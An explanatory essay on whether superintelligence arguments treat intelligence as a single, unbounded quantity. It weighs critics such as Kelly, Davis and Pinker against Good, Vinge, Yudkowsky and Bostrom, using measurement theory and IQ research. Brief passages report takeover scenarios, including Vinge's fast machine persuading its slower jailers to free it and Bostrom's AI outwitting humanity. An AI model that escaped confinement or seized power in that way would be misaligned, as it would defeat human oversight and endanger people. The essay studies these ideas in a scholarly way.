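# Superintelligence as a single, unlimited quantity of intelligence: the critics, the replies and the original arguments

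## What does "smarter than humans" mean?

Superintelligence is a hypothetical intelligence, usually pictured as an AI system, that greatly outperforms humans in virtually every domain of interest. An intelligence explosion is the rapid growth in ability that would follow if AI systems designed better AI systems, which then did the same. Much of the argument that advanced AI could be catastrophic depends on one or both ideas.

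Critics often complain that both ideas treat intelligence as one quantity, something like an IQ score with no upper limit. On this view, a mouse has a little, a person has more, and a future machine could have any amount. The critics argue that if intelligence is nothing like that, "smarter than humans" has no clear meaning, and neither does a forecast that depends on the phrase. Judging this complaint requires a few terms from measurement theory and the psychology of mental testing. It also requires distinguishing the claims under attack, of which there are at least four.

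The main texts in the dispute are these:

- **1965.** The statistician I. J. Good, a colleague of Alan Turing, publishes "Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine", the original statement of the intelligence explosion.
- **2010.** The philosopher David Chalmers turns Good's reasoning into numbered premises. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, first assumes that intelligence is a single measurable thing and then tries to do without the assumption.
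- **2014.** The philosopher Nick Bostrom publishes *Superintelligence* (2014), the book that gave the word its usual definition.
- **2014.** The computer scientist Ernest Davis writes a critical review of Bostrom's book.
- **2017.** Kevin Kelly, a founding editor of the magazine *Wired*, publishes the essay "The Myth of a Superhuman AI".
- **December 2025.** Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, argue in public over whether general intelligence exists at all.

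### One number or many

A single scale gives each mind one number, so anyone can rank any two minds. The alternative is a capability profile, which lists a system's levels across many capabilities without combining them into one score. A capability is what a system can do in a stated kind of task, such as programming or persuasion.

Much discussion of AI assumes that intelligence can be ranked on a single scale. Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) call this assumption the linear model. It places chess programs and other narrow systems below humans, human-level AI alongside them, and superintelligence above them. Their paper, *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, points out that a graph of exponentially growing intelligence plots intelligence against time. Such a graph can't be drawn unless levels of intelligence can be ordered.

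Anyone can turn a profile into a single number by choosing weights for the capabilities and adding up. The trouble lies in the choosing. Take two imaginary systems, scored out of 100:

| | Programming | Persuasion | Reading a cluttered scene |
|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 90 | 60 | 20 |
| System B | 50 | 55 | 80 |

With equal weights, B leads by about 62 to 57. If programming counts twice, A leads by 65 to 59. Chilson and Schwitzgebel argue more generally that for any formula that gives a system an intelligence of 3.56, another formula, about as plausible, gives it a very different figure. The choice of weights matters here because each system scores higher than the other in at least one column. If A led in all three, any sensible set of weights would put it first.

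### Kinds of scale

Even if everyone agreed on a formula, the kind of number it produced would still matter, because different kinds permit different arithmetic. The psychologist S. S. Stevens set out the standard classification in 1946.

An ordinal scale only ranks things. Finishing places in a race, for example, show that the winner beat the runner-up, but not by how much. An interval scale has equal steps but an arbitrary zero. A difference of ten degrees Celsius is the same anywhere on the scale, but 20 °C is not twice as hot as 10 °C, since the same temperatures in Fahrenheit are 68 and 50. "Twice as much" only has a meaning on a ratio scale, which has equal steps and a true zero. Length has such a scale, and two one-metre rods laid end to end match a two-metre rod. The idea goes back to Euclid, for whom, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Measurement in Science*,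 one line measures another when the second is a whole multiple of the first.

Different instruments can measure the same attribute on different kinds of scale. *On measurement scales neither ordinal nor interval* gives the example of the thermoscope, which only ranks places as hotter or colder. Under the textbook rules, a researcher with a thermoscope should not even compare the average temperatures of two groups of places.

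An ordinal scale, which records only rank order, is enough for the claim that a machine is smarter than every human. Claims that a machine is "a thousand times smarter" or that "intelligence will grow exponentially" need more than rank order. Suppose there are four generations of machine, each smarter than the last. One observer labels them 1, 2, 4 and 8 and concludes that intelligence doubles with each generation. Another labels them 1, 2, 3 and 4 and concludes that it grows by the same amount each time. Both sets of labels are equally valid on an ordinal scale because both preserve the order.

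Some definitions of superintelligence implicitly require more than a ranking. Chalmers suggests that a superintelligent system would be at least as far beyond the cleverest human as the cleverest human is beyond a mouse. Comparing those two distances requires at least a scale on which distances have a meaning. Bostrom's definition applies domain by domain, so it does not need a common scale across domains, though "greatly exceeds" still requires some idea of distance within each one.

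### What an IQ score is

IQ was originally a quotient. Early testers divided a child's mental age by the child's actual age and multiplied by 100, so a six-year-old who could do what nine-year-olds typically do scored 150. Modern tests no longer use a quotient. Their makers give the test to a large representative sample, a step the OpenStax textbook chapter *Measures of Intelligence* calls norming. They set the average at 100 and scale the results so that one standard deviation, the usual measure of how widely scores vary, equals 15 points. A score of 115 is then one standard deviation above the average for people of that age, and 130 puts a person in roughly the top 2 percent.

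An IQ score therefore shows how someone performed relative to a group. In *A Misuse of IQ Scores*, Beaujean, Benson and colleagues (2018) explain that a score of 100 shows only that someone did as well as the average member of the norming group, not what their actual level of ability is. A standard deviation describes how much a particular group happened to vary, so it isn't a unit like the kelvin, which is a fixed amount of temperature. If the group's members had been more alike, the same above-average performance would have earned a higher score.

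The psychologist Richard Haier counts intelligence testing among psychology's great successes, but in *Increased intelligence is a myth (so far)* (2014) he argues that a person with an IQ of 130 is not 30 percent smarter than a person with an IQ of 100, and that a rise from 100 to 103 is not the same change as a rise from 133 to 136. He was criticizing a series of studies that claimed to have raised people's intelligence with a few weeks of memory training. In his view, researchers would need a ratio scale of intelligence to show such an increase, and none exists.

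Specialists disagree about what type of measurement scale IQ is. Haier classes it as an interval scale but adds that the scores only estimate a rank order, which fits the label badly. Beaujean and colleagues hold that it is ordinal at best. Michell (2008), in *Is psychometrics pathological science*, goes further and objects that psychologists assume mental abilities are quantities, with no research programme that tests the assumption. None of these positions justifies the phrase "twice as intelligent". The scores still predict many real-world outcomes, and Beaujean and colleagues concede that treating them as interval measurements probably does little harm to group statistics such as correlations. Problems arise when someone treats a score as an amount of intelligence, or extends the scale beyond the population whose results define it.

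IQ tests assume that scores follow a normal curve, on which the highest scorer among the roughly eight billion people alive would have an IQ of around 195. Bostrom considers an AI with an IQ of 6,455. That is about 424 standard deviations above the human average, and on the same curve, the odds of a person scoring that high are one in a number some 39,000 digits long. No population exists against which anyone could norm the score. Bostrom makes much the same point as the critics, that we would have no idea what an AI with that score could do. It might be a bundle of special-purpose algorithms that are superb at test questions and not much else.

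Haier recounts that the psychologist Arthur Jensen proposed a measure that might supply the missing ratio scale, the time in milliseconds that a person takes to complete standardised mental tasks. Milliseconds have a true zero, so 200 milliseconds is twice 100. This approach may be promising for people, because faster processing goes with higher test scores. For machines, it measures at least a different thing, because most writers on the subject distinguish speed from intelligence. Chalmers, for example, stipulates that extra speed with no other relevant change does not count as extra intelligence.

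### What g is

IQ rests on a statistical finding that has held up for more than a century. In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman noticed that pupils who did well in one school subject tended to do well in the others, even when the subjects had little in common. On a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one, the correlation was 0.83 between marks in classics and French, and 0.40 between musical ability and telling pitches apart. All the correlations in his table were positive, and later batteries of mental tests have repeatedly shown the same pattern.

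Factor analysis summarises a table of correlations with a small number of underlying variables. Applied to mental tests, it yields one general factor, which Spearman called g. Typically, g accounts for 40 to 50 percent of the differences between people on a given test. An IQ score estimates where a person stands on g, though Haier warns against equating the two, since some tests reflect g more strongly than others.

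The g factor is a statistic about how people differ, though it is easily mistaken for a substance in the head. If everyone had identical abilities, there would be no differences to correlate and so no g, even if nobody had become less able. It is also unsettled why scores on different tests correlate positively. Godfrey Thomson, an early critic of Spearman, showed that these correlations could arise without any general ability if each test draws on a sample of many small, independent abilities and the samples overlap.

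This makes g a poor yardstick for a machine. In one sample of Scottish adults, arithmetic scores correlated with vocabulary scores at 0.48, so an adult's arithmetic score was a fair guide to their vocabulary. A pocket calculator is better at arithmetic than all of those adults but has no vocabulary. Current language models score above the human average on IQ tests, but Chilson and Schwitzgebel argue that this does not establish human-level ability across the board, because the link between such puzzles and wider abilities is a finding about humans. Chalmers raised the same doubt in 2010.

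Whether abilities correlate in AI systems is a separate empirical question, which researchers have begun to study by applying factor analysis to models' scores. But a general factor (g) found this way would only show how the models compare with one another, so a g score in the thousands would mean no more than an IQ in the thousands.

### Four claims that travel together

The picture of an IQ score with no top packs several claims into one image:

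1. Intelligence has one dimension.
2. Intelligence has no upper limit.
3. Intelligence is general: the same ability serves for a wide range of tasks.
4. More intelligence brings more power to whoever has it.

A person could accept any one of the four claims and reject the other three without contradiction. But because the claims are presented together, an objection to one can seem like an objection to all of them.

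Someone might think that intelligence is simply skill at the abstract puzzles in IQ tests. Intelligence would then have a single dimension, since the share of puzzles solved ranks everybody. But that share cannot exceed 100 percent. The skill is also of little use for anything except puzzles, and being the best at it does not put people in charge of the world.

A mathematician might believe only that intelligence has no limit, because there is always a harder theorem to prove. She regards proof, music and tact as separate talents that can each improve forever. She thinks they have no common measure and that improving one doesn't improve the others. She also thinks that money and armies, rather than intelligence, determine who has power.

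Chilson and Schwitzgebel come close to holding only the third claim. They treat intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in environments, and call it more general when it covers a wider range of goals and environments. They deny that this range can be reduced to one number, and add that no finite being could succeed at every goal in every environment. That last point limits breadth but leaves open how good a system might become at any given task. Someone who also said that skill at each task has a limit, and that a versatile mind without money, allies or hands stays weak, would hold only the third claim.

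The fourth matters most for arguments about danger, and it too can hold without the others. Suppose intelligence is a collection of loosely related skills, each with its own upper limit, and code-breaking is one of them. A code-breaker who reads every enemy message cannot get any better at code-breaking and may be hopeless at everything else, but her work could still win the war for her side.

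## What do Kevin Kelly and other critics object to?

Kevin Kelly wrote his essay because audiences at his talks kept asking whether AIs would become so much smarter than people that they would take every job and resource and drive humanity to extinction. In the version on his website, The Technium, titled *The Myth of a Superhuman AI*, he traces this worry to five assumptions for which he finds no evidence. He counters them with five claims that he calls heresies and considers better supported.

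| What believers assume, according to Kelly | Kelly's counter-claim |
|---|---|
| AI is already getting smarter than us, exponentially | Intelligence has more than one dimension, so "smarter than humans" means nothing |
| AIs will have general-purpose intelligence, as we do | Human minds are not general-purpose, and AIs won't be either |
| Human intelligence can run on silicon | Cost will limit the copying of human thought into other materials |
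| Intelligence can grow without limit | No dimension of intelligence is infinite |
| An exploding superintelligence could solve most of our problems | Intelligence is only one of the things progress requires |

The columns don't quite match because Kelly's list of what believers assume leaves out his main target, the idea that intelligence has a single dimension. He thinks people who talk about AI "getting smarter" take that idea for granted, so he attacks it first.

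### The ladder and the squirrel

Kelly writes that most technical people picture intelligence as a single line, and he cites a graph in Bostrom's *Superintelligence* as an example. He compares such graphs to a scale of loudness, on which a small animal is quiet and a genius is loud. This makes it easy to imagine the line continuing past the genius to something much louder.

He also compares the line to the ladder in an old, mistaken view of evolution, in which fish climb to become reptiles, then mammals, then primates and finally humans. Kelly prefers a circular chart that David Hillis of the University of Texas devised from DNA. It puts the earliest life at the centre, with lineages branching outwards and every living species on the rim. Each species has some three billion years of unbroken reproduction behind it, so a cockroach is as highly evolved as a person.

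This comparison proves less than Kelly wants, because shared ancestry cannot settle whether animals can be ranked on a particular trait. Cheetahs and snails are equally evolved, for example, but cheetahs are faster.

Kelly's better evidence comes from animals. He argues that if intelligence had one dimension, zoologists should be able to rank animals as different as an octopus, a parrot, a gorilla and a blue whale, but there is no scientific evidence of such a ranking. Researchers instead have many measures for many types of cognition. Kelly says a squirrel can remember exactly where it left several thousand acorns, for years, which no human could do, though the squirrel is dimmer than a human in other ways. Machines' abilities are uneven too. A calculator excels at arithmetic, and a search engine stores every word on six billion web pages. Kelly admits that animals might share some general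 intelligence that nobody has learned to measure.

Kelly concludes that AIs will be different from people rather than superior to them. Inventors first tried to fly with flapping wings, but they succeeded with propellers and a fixed wing, a way of flying that no animal uses. Kelly expects engineers to invent equally alien ways of thinking, and he considers that alienness the main benefit of AI.

Even if intelligence has many dimensions, that alone would not stop a machine from leading in all of them. Kelly also predicts that AIs will beat people at many kinds of thinking, but that "no one entity will do all we do better". He points to physical machines. Two centuries after the industrial revolution, some machine can outrun, outlift or outcut any human, but no single machine beats an average person at everything physical. That is weak evidence about what is possible, because for most of those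 two centuries engineers were building machines for particular jobs.

### The Swiss Army knife

Kelly's stronger reason for the prediction is an engineering rule: "You cannot optimize every dimension." A mind that tried to do everything would be like a Swiss Army knife, passable at many jobs but very good at none, and specialised minds would beat it at each job. He thinks people overlook this because they believe their own minds are general-purpose. In his view, human intelligence is a very specific kind that evolved to keep one species alive on one planet, and it would sit in a corner of a map of all possible minds. Yann LeCun's later case against general intelligence also starts from the claim that human minds are specialised.

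The rule compares a general machine with specialised machines, but superintelligence involves a comparison with human beings, who are also full of compromises if Kelly is right. A general machine could be worse than a specialised machine at a given task and still be much better at it than a human.

Trade-offs also depend on the resources available. A bigger suitcase can hold both more shoes and more shirts. A brain has to fit in a skull and run on what its owner eats, but a data centre doesn't. Kelly would need to show that trade-offs keep a machine below human level in at least one mode of thinking, however large the machine gets. He claims only that he sees no evidence anyone could build a mind that maximises every mode.

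### The rest of Kelly's case

Believers in superintelligence often argue that any universal computer can carry out any computation, so a silicon machine could run a human mind. Kelly replies that this equivalence holds only with unlimited memory and time. In real time, the material matters, so he expects very human-like thought to need very human-like tissue. The closer engineers come to real brain tissue, the more sense it makes to have a child instead. If he is right, silicon copies of human minds are unlikely, but his argument doesn't rule out powerful minds of other kinds, which he expects silicon to produce.

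Kelly asked AI experts for evidence that AI's intelligence is growing exponentially, and reports that all of them agreed there was no metric for intelligence. Ray Kurzweil, the best-known advocate of exponential progress, told him that AI advances by levels, and that each extra level takes exponentially more computation and complexity. Kelly infers that only the inputs are growing exponentially, while the output rises one level at a time.

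But levels of intelligence give only a ranking, and a ranking cannot show whether intelligence is doubling or growing steadily. Without a metric, Kelly has no more basis for denying that AIs are getting twice as smart every few years than the believers have for claiming it.

Kelly's remaining objections are that every dimension of cognition has a limit and that discovery takes experiments as well as thought. He calls the neglect of experiments "thinkism".

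Kelly names Stephen Hawking, Elon Musk, Max Tegmark, Sam Harris and Bill Gates among those who believe a takeover is likely, but he quotes none of them on what intelligence is. The only believer he quotes at any length is Kurzweil, who told him that AI does not improve explosively. Kelly's evidence that anyone thinks intelligence has a single dimension is Bostrom's graph.

At the end Kelly softens his position. He writes that someone might yet discover a universal metric for intelligence, and that the chance of a singularity, a runaway growth in AI, is "greater than zero". He compares it to an asteroid strike, which is worth some preparation but shouldn't guide policy. This is hard to reconcile with his opening claim that "smarter than humans" is meaningless, because then there would be no event to have a probability. His list of possible minds also includes one that can create a greater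 mind, which can create a greater one, and so on. That is an intelligence explosion, and the word "greater" implies that minds can be ranked. Kelly's considered view seems to be that nobody can yet measure overall intelligence and that the idea is a poor guide to AI, which is more defensible than calling it meaningless.

### Davis on Bostrom's equations

Ernest Davis of New York University had made a narrower objection three years earlier. In *Ethical Guidelines for A Superintelligence* (2014), his review of Bostrom's book, Davis praised the opening chapters as the best survey he had seen of the possible routes to superhuman intelligence, then listed the assumptions he considered unjustified. One is that intelligence is a "potentially infinite quantity" with a well-defined, one-dimensional value. Davis explains in a footnote that by "infinite" he means limited only by the finite size of the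 universe and similar cosmological facts, so he is accusing Bostrom of setting the limit absurdly high rather than of denying that one exists.

Davis attributes the picture to Bostrom alone, citing Bostrom's differential equations for intelligence. These are better evidence than a graph because they describe how fast intelligence changes. A rate of change requires steps of known size, so a mere ranking of minds would not be enough.

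Davis expects Bostrom to answer that the equations are only a simplification. He replies that the argument depends "rather strongly" on it, especially the part where Bostrom expects AI to go quickly from human to superhuman intelligence.

Davis grants that some quantities connected with intelligence, such as processing speed, brain size and memory, do fit on a single scale. But he says that nobody knows how they relate to intelligence across species, and that they don't seem particularly related to differences between people. The claim about people goes too far for processing speed, since Haier reports that faster processing is associated with higher test scores.

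The dispute about timing concerns an example that Bostrom takes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, in which the gap in intelligence between Einstein and the village idiot is tiny compared with the gap between a human and a mouse. Davis calls this "true and important", so he accepts at least a rough ordering of intelligence. But he denies that the size of a gap predicts how long AI will take to cross it. His reason is that Einstein's gifts were rare, and scientists understand them less well than the abilities everyone shares. AI could therefore take longer to get from the village idiot's level to Einstein's than from a mouse's level to the village idiot's.

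Bostrom also suggests that a machine with human intelligence would become superintelligent if its builders made it faster and bigger. Davis answers that speed only saves time. If machine B runs ten times as fast as machine A, A can still do whatever B does if it has enough time. Kelly, by contrast, says time can be a matter of life and death in the real world. His point holds in a contest, where a chess player who needs ten times as long loses on the clock. Davis's argument also applies only to speed, and he says nobody knows what making the machine bigger would do.

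Davis also questions two of Bostrom's assumptions about power. Bostrom observes that a fairly small increase in brain size and complexity gave humanity great power over the physical world. Davis points out that a much larger increase came before humans appeared and had no such effect. Bostrom compares a supercomputer's relation to us with a human's relation to a mouse, and Davis asks, "what if it is like the relation of an elephant to a mouse?" An elephant has a much larger brain than a mouse but has never controlled the planet. These examples undermine the idea that power grows in proportion to intelligence, but they are not very reassuring, because the next increase in intelligence could still bring a large gain in power.

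The other assumption is that great intelligence amounts to near-omnipotence. Davis writes that the machine in Bostrom's scenarios quickly acquires unprecedented technology and powers of manipulation, and outwits the united efforts of eight billion people. Davis sees the same assumption in the promised benefits, which include virtually eliminating the danger from asteroids, supervolcanoes and natural pandemics.

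### Pinker's gadgets

*We're told to fear robots*, a Popular Science article adapted from the psychologist Steven Pinker's book *Enlightenment Now* (2018), describes the fear of an AI takeover as a relic of the Great Chain of Being, the medieval ranking of all creatures from lowest to highest. According to Pinker, believers in a takeover treat intelligence as a magic potion. In their view, humans have more of it than animals, a future AI will have more than humans, and whoever has more does as they like with the rest. He calls this the fallacy of intelligence as a "boundless continuum of potency" and thinks it produces nonsensical questions about when AI will exceed the human level.

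Pinker sees intelligence as "a contraption of gadgets", a set of modules that each hold knowledge of how to pursue certain goals in certain domains. People have modules for finding food and charming mates. Computers can have some modules that people have, such as for recognising faces, and others that people lack, such as for simulating the climate. He argues that faster processing cannot replace acquiring knowledge from the world, one domain at a time. He therefore finds artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine with the full breadth of human abilities, a "barely coherent" concept. Even if an AGI existed, he says, it would be "an impotent brain in a vat" unless humans cooperated with it. He argues separately that intelligence does not bring a desire to dominate.

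Pinker attributes the picture of intelligence as a potion to unnamed "technology commentators". He quotes Musk and Hawking in the passage, but only on how dangerous AI is, not on how intelligence is measured. In *A detailed critique of one section*, Émile Torres examined the opening of Pinker's chapter on existential threats and complained that he cites hardly any scholars in the field and often relies on popular articles. One was an article on superintelligence that Torres had written for the general readers of *Salon*.

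Pinker's examples of narrow AI are dated. In 2018 he called each system an idiot savant, cited a captioning program that described an impending plane crash as an airplane parked on the tarmac, and said he knew of no projects to build an AGI. He still defended the underlying view after ChatGPT appeared. In Joseph Walker's podcast conversation *David Deutsch & Steven Pinker (First Ever Public Dialogue)*, he traced the mistake of treating intelligence as a single quantity to IQ testing. He said people suppose that Einstein had more general intelligence than the man in the street, and that engineers could purify this intelligence and put even more of it into a computer.

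Deutsch, a physicist and a pioneer of quantum computing, replied that a universal computer can be programmed to perform any computation that a physical object can perform, so some program must amount to an AGI. Pinker accepted that such a machine was possible in theory, given arbitrary time and computing power, but doubted that anyone should want it, because specialisation is so much more efficient. He thought nobody should hope that ChatGPT will eventually drive a car, since driving requires different knowledge and happens on different timescales. Deutsch gave washing machines as a counterexample. They once had custom circuits, until general-purpose chips became so cheap that manufacturers preferred to program those instead. Pinker replied that the same chip would be a bad choice for a modern video game.

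Both examples are sound, and together they show that the better choice depends on cost and how demanding the task is. When Pinker conceded to Deutsch, he moved from doubting that the concept makes sense to doubting that the machine is worth building.

### A sentence in the Stanford Encyclopedia

The philosopher Vincent Müller gave the most careful version of the objection in 2020, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence and Robotics*. He wrote that Kurzweil and Bostrom "seem to assume" that intelligence has one dimension and that intelligent agents are totally ordered, meaning that for any two different agents, one ranks above the other. Strictly, this rules out ties, which no argument about superintelligence needs to do. Müller cited no passage from either author. His reason was that neither "discusses intelligence at any length" in their books.

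The charge of treating intelligence as a single quantity fits Kurzweil better than Bostrom. Müller summarises Kurzweil's argument as one about computing power, which is a single quantity, and criticises the step from processing power to intelligence. Bostrom defines superintelligence domain by domain and distrusts enormous IQ scores.

Müller has since rewritten the entry, and *New in this Archive* (2026), the encyclopedia's list of changes, dates the revision to 27 March 2026. The section on superintelligence no longer contains the sentence about one dimension and total order. Müller gives no reason for the cut, and he still lists the role of central terms such as utility and agency among the open questions. He also reports that avoiding an existential catastrophe from AGI has become a common theme at major AI companies, and that the expectation that something important will happen at roughly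 human level drives some of the current investment. Pinker's remark that no such projects exist is out of date.

### If the critics were right

The critics do not all reject the same parts of the picture:

| | One dimension | No upper limit | General | Brings power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kelly | Denies | Denies | Denies | Says it is not enough alone |
| Davis | Denies | Doubts | Accepts as possible | Denies that power must keep pace |
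| Pinker | Denies | Denies | Denies | Denies |
| Müller (2020) | Calls it unexamined | No objection | No objection | No objection |

If intelligence has many dimensions and no agreed way to combine them, "smarter than humans" is ill-defined as an overall comparison. That would be a serious fault in any forecast that relies on the phrase, but not in a forecast that AI will write better software than any human team. It would not make any particular machine impossible. Müller's sentence would support a still weaker conclusion, that two influential authors left a premise undefended.

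Kelly's prediction that no one entity will do everything better comes closest to ruling out superintelligence, but Bostrom's definition requires superiority in virtually all domains, not every one. A machine that far outperformed humans at everything except telling jokes would be a superintelligence, and Kelly's prediction would still be true. The trade-offs would rule out superintelligence only if they held machines back in many domains that matter, and Kelly offers no argument that they will. If Pinker is right to prefer specialised tools, general machines would be a bad investment, which is a reason to expect fewer of them.

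If Davis's objection to the equations is right, it shows only that the rise from human to superhuman ability could be slow. If his points about power are right, the resulting AI would be less dangerous than Bostrom fears, but still not safe. Davis calls a general AI "potentially dangerous" and writes that he would not object to restrictions that stopped AI research far short of human intelligence.

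## What did the original arguments say about intelligence?

The critics cite few passages in which anyone treats intelligence as one quantity. Most definitions of intelligence in the founding texts refer to many abilities. But some of the same authors also drew intelligence as a line, so the critics did not invent the idea.

### "All the intellectual activities"

Good (1965) begins *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* by claiming that human survival depends on building such a machine early. He defined it as a machine that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man ...". A machine that proved theorems far better than any mathematician but told worse jokes than a good comedian would not qualify. Good never has to combine abilities into a total, because his machine surpasses everyone in each activity separately.

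Good's next step requires even fewer assumptions about intelligence. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can. Good concludes that an "intelligence explosion" would follow and leave human intelligence far behind. He uses this wording, which suggests a single scale of intelligence, to describe the result, but the process itself is driven by skill at designing machines.

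Good thought computers and people had different strengths. In an excerpt from his paper on the website organism.earth, he gives machines the advantage "in speed and accuracy for routine calculation" and people the advantage in imagination. He thought a computer's pulses might well come a million times faster than the brain's, but he still expected an ultraintelligent machine to need a huge number of parts working at once. He guessed that people would build the first one in their own image, out of "vast artificial neural circuitry". He expected ultraintelligent machines to design the later ones, and he declined to guess what principles they would use. His account therefore allows for the alien ways of thinking that Kelly predicts.

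### Faster minds and better minds

The mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge popularised the word "singularity" for the point at which machines overtake people. In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), he predicted "entities with greater than human intelligence" within thirty years. He doesn't define that phrase, and it sounds like a ranking on one scale. Later in the essay, though, he distinguishes two ways an intelligence could be greater than human.

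Vinge distinguishes "weak superhumanity", a mind like ours that runs much faster, from "strong superhumanity", which is something more, though he admits that he can't say precisely what. He doubts that a dog's mind running at very high speed would gain any human insight, even after a thousand years of living as a dog. The result might be different, he adds, if someone cleverly rewired the dog's mind first.

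Vinge's dog example makes a stronger point than Davis's remark that speed only saves time, because for some minds no amount of extra time is enough. But Vinge also thought that speed alone could make a machine impossible to confine. He compares such a machine to a prisoner whose jailers think a million times more slowly. Over years of his own time, the prisoner could surely think of some "helpful advice" that would also set him free.

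Two other remarks show that Vinge did not equate intelligence with IQ. He wrote that a person with a doctorate and a good computer workstation could probably get full marks on any written intelligence test. If he had meant test scores, greater-than-human intelligence would already have existed in 1993. He also expected a strongly superhuman intelligence to be a "Society of Mind", the AI researcher Marvin Minsky's term for a mind composed of many simpler parts. This is close to the "contraption of gadgets" that Pinker took as a reason to doubt that superintelligence makes sense.

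Vinge comes closest to treating intelligence as a single, unlimited quantity when he imagines a willing slave with "1000 times your capabilities in every way". The multiple has no clear meaning for a capability such as tact. But he is describing a pleasant dream about safe machines, and his forecast doesn't depend on the number.

### Intelligence as hitting a small target

Yudkowsky discussed the meaning of intelligence at more length than Good or Vinge. In a draft chapter for the 2008 book *Global Catastrophic Risks*, Yudkowsky (2006) warns readers not to confuse general intelligence with g, the statistical factor behind IQ. General intelligence, as he uses the term, is the capacity, shared by all humans, to handle a wide range of mental tasks that other species cannot even understand. He says g reflects only the variation among people, which he compares to "millimeter height differences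 among a species of giants".

Pinker and Yudkowsky both blame IQ testing for a mistaken idea of intelligence, but Pinker thinks the mistake makes people expect too much of AI, while Yudkowsky thinks it makes them expect too little. He says they imagine "book-smarts-in-a-box", a machine that is brilliant at chess or mathematics but no better than anyone else at persuasion, predicting people's behavior, or long-term strategy. He counts all of these as intelligence, since "social skills reside in the brain, not the liver".

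If intelligence includes every mental ability, the claim that intelligence brings power means little more than that being good at things brings power. The claim still has some content, because intelligence doesn't include claws, money or weapons. Yudkowsky's evidence is that humans started with poor claws and teeth and no money, and had to invent guns.

He also asks readers to imagine a map of all possible minds, with humanity in a tiny circle in one corner. He writes that two AI designs might have less in common than a person and a petunia. Yudkowsky used the map to warn against expecting machines to have human motives. Eleven years later, Kelly used almost the same map in his case against superhuman AI. The map is compatible with both arguments, because it shows that minds could differ in many ways but not whether some of them would outdo people at most of what people do.

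The chapter describes general intelligence without saying how anyone would measure it. Yudkowsky made a proposal for that in two blog posts in October 2008. The first, "Measuring Optimization Power", starts from a system that prefers some outcomes to others, and measures how small a target the system hits:

optimisation power = log₂ (number of possible outcomes ÷ number at least as good as the one achieved)

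Optimisation power is measured in bits. If one possible outcome in 1,024 is at least as good as the one the system achieved, the system's optimisation power is 10 bits. If only one in about a million is at least as good, it is 20 bits.

The second post, Yudkowsky (2008), *Efficient Cross-Domain Optimization*, adds that intelligence is optimisation power divided by the resources used. An alternative measure would account for how much earlier optimisation went into making the system. If two programs find equally good chess moves but one needs a tenth of the computing time, they have equal optimisation power and the faster one is more efficient. Neither is intelligent in the full sense, because "cross-domain" excludes programs that can only play chess.

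Of all the definitions, this looks most like a single scale, since dividing bits by resources gives a number. It is a scale for one task and one resource. But the ranking can depend on which resource is counted, because a system that uses little time may use a lot of electricity. The formula also has no rule for combining results in chess and diplomacy. Anyone who wanted one total would have to choose weights, which is the problem Chilson and Schwitzgebel raise about every overall score.

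In a follow-up post, *Economic Definition of Intelligence?*, Yudkowsky goes through 71 definitions collected by the AI researcher Shane Legg. He complains that the 53 from dictionaries and psychologists are "black boxes containing human parts", meaning that they explain intelligence in terms of other human abilities that also need explaining. He prefers some of the 18 from AI researchers. One of those is Kurzweil's. Müller accused both Kurzweil and Bostrom of leaving intelligence undiscussed, but Kurzweil defines it as the ability to make the best use of limited resources, including time, to achieve goals.

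The idea of efficient optimisation then became more or less the standard view at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded. Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon adopted it in their 2012 paper "Intelligence Explosion: Evidence and Import". MIRI's 2013 post *What is Intelligence?* started from a similar definition by Legg and Marcus Hutter, the "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". The post presents this as a working definition, arguing that people discussed self-driving cars seriously without waiting for a precise definition of the term.

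### Bostrom's domains

In his book, Bostrom defines a superintelligence as any intellect that "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans in virtually ...". Like Good, he compares performance domain by domain, but his standard is slightly lower because "virtually all" permits a few failures and "of interest" removes skills that nobody cares about. Choosing the domains of interest is itself a crude form of weighting, because it excludes some abilities entirely. But it is much easier to agree on those domains than on exact weights, and a machine with a large enough lead would qualify under almost any reasonable choice.

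The definition can change when others restate it. Brundage (2015), in *Taking superintelligence seriously*, a largely favourable review, describes a system that "vastly exceeds human levels of intelligence in virtually all areas". He refers to levels of intelligence instead of performance, which sounds more like a measured quantity, although he keeps the comparison by area.

Bostrom then distinguishes three forms of superintelligence. *Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group guide to the chapter, summarises them:

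- **Speed.** The system does what a human mind can do, but much faster.
- **Collective.** Many smaller intellects work together. This suits tasks that divide into parts, and the system improves when someone adds members or organises them better.
- **Quality.** The system can do intellectual tasks that humans in practice cannot do at all. It need not be better or faster than people at the things they can do.

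In *Will Artificial Intelligence Surpass Our Own?*, his review of the book in Scientific American, the neuroscientist Christof Koch uses Einstein to illustrate speed. Einstein took a decade to develop general relativity, and Koch suggests that a fast enough machine might do it within an hour of first thinking about spacetime. His example of the collective form is a team of Einsteins.

Only speed has an obvious ratio scale. Headcount also has a true zero, but as the reading-group guide points out, ten people looking for a fact online will find it only a little sooner than one person. The guide adds that it isn't obvious how to multiply quality by a particular factor. So if one system is faster and another has better ideas, Bostrom's scheme doesn't determine which is more intelligent.

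He sees no need to decide because he thinks any of the three forms could eventually build the other two. They differ in "direct reach", meaning the tasks each can do itself, but their "indirect reach" would then be the same. If he is right, it matters little which form comes first. But he could be wrong about what such systems could invent. A large collective of mediocre minds might never produce a better mind, just as Vinge's fast dog might never produce a human insight.

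Bostrom rejects familiar measures such as IQ, or the Elo ratings that rank chess players, as no use for superhuman general AI, though he writes that it would be convenient to rate any mind with one. His example of the AI with an IQ of 6,455 follows on page 93. He then considers newer tests that might work for machines as well as people. He thinks these could help AI research, but that even a good one would not show what a superhuman score meant for a system's "ability to achieve practically important outcomes in the world". He therefore describes what a superintelligence could do in particular kinds of task.

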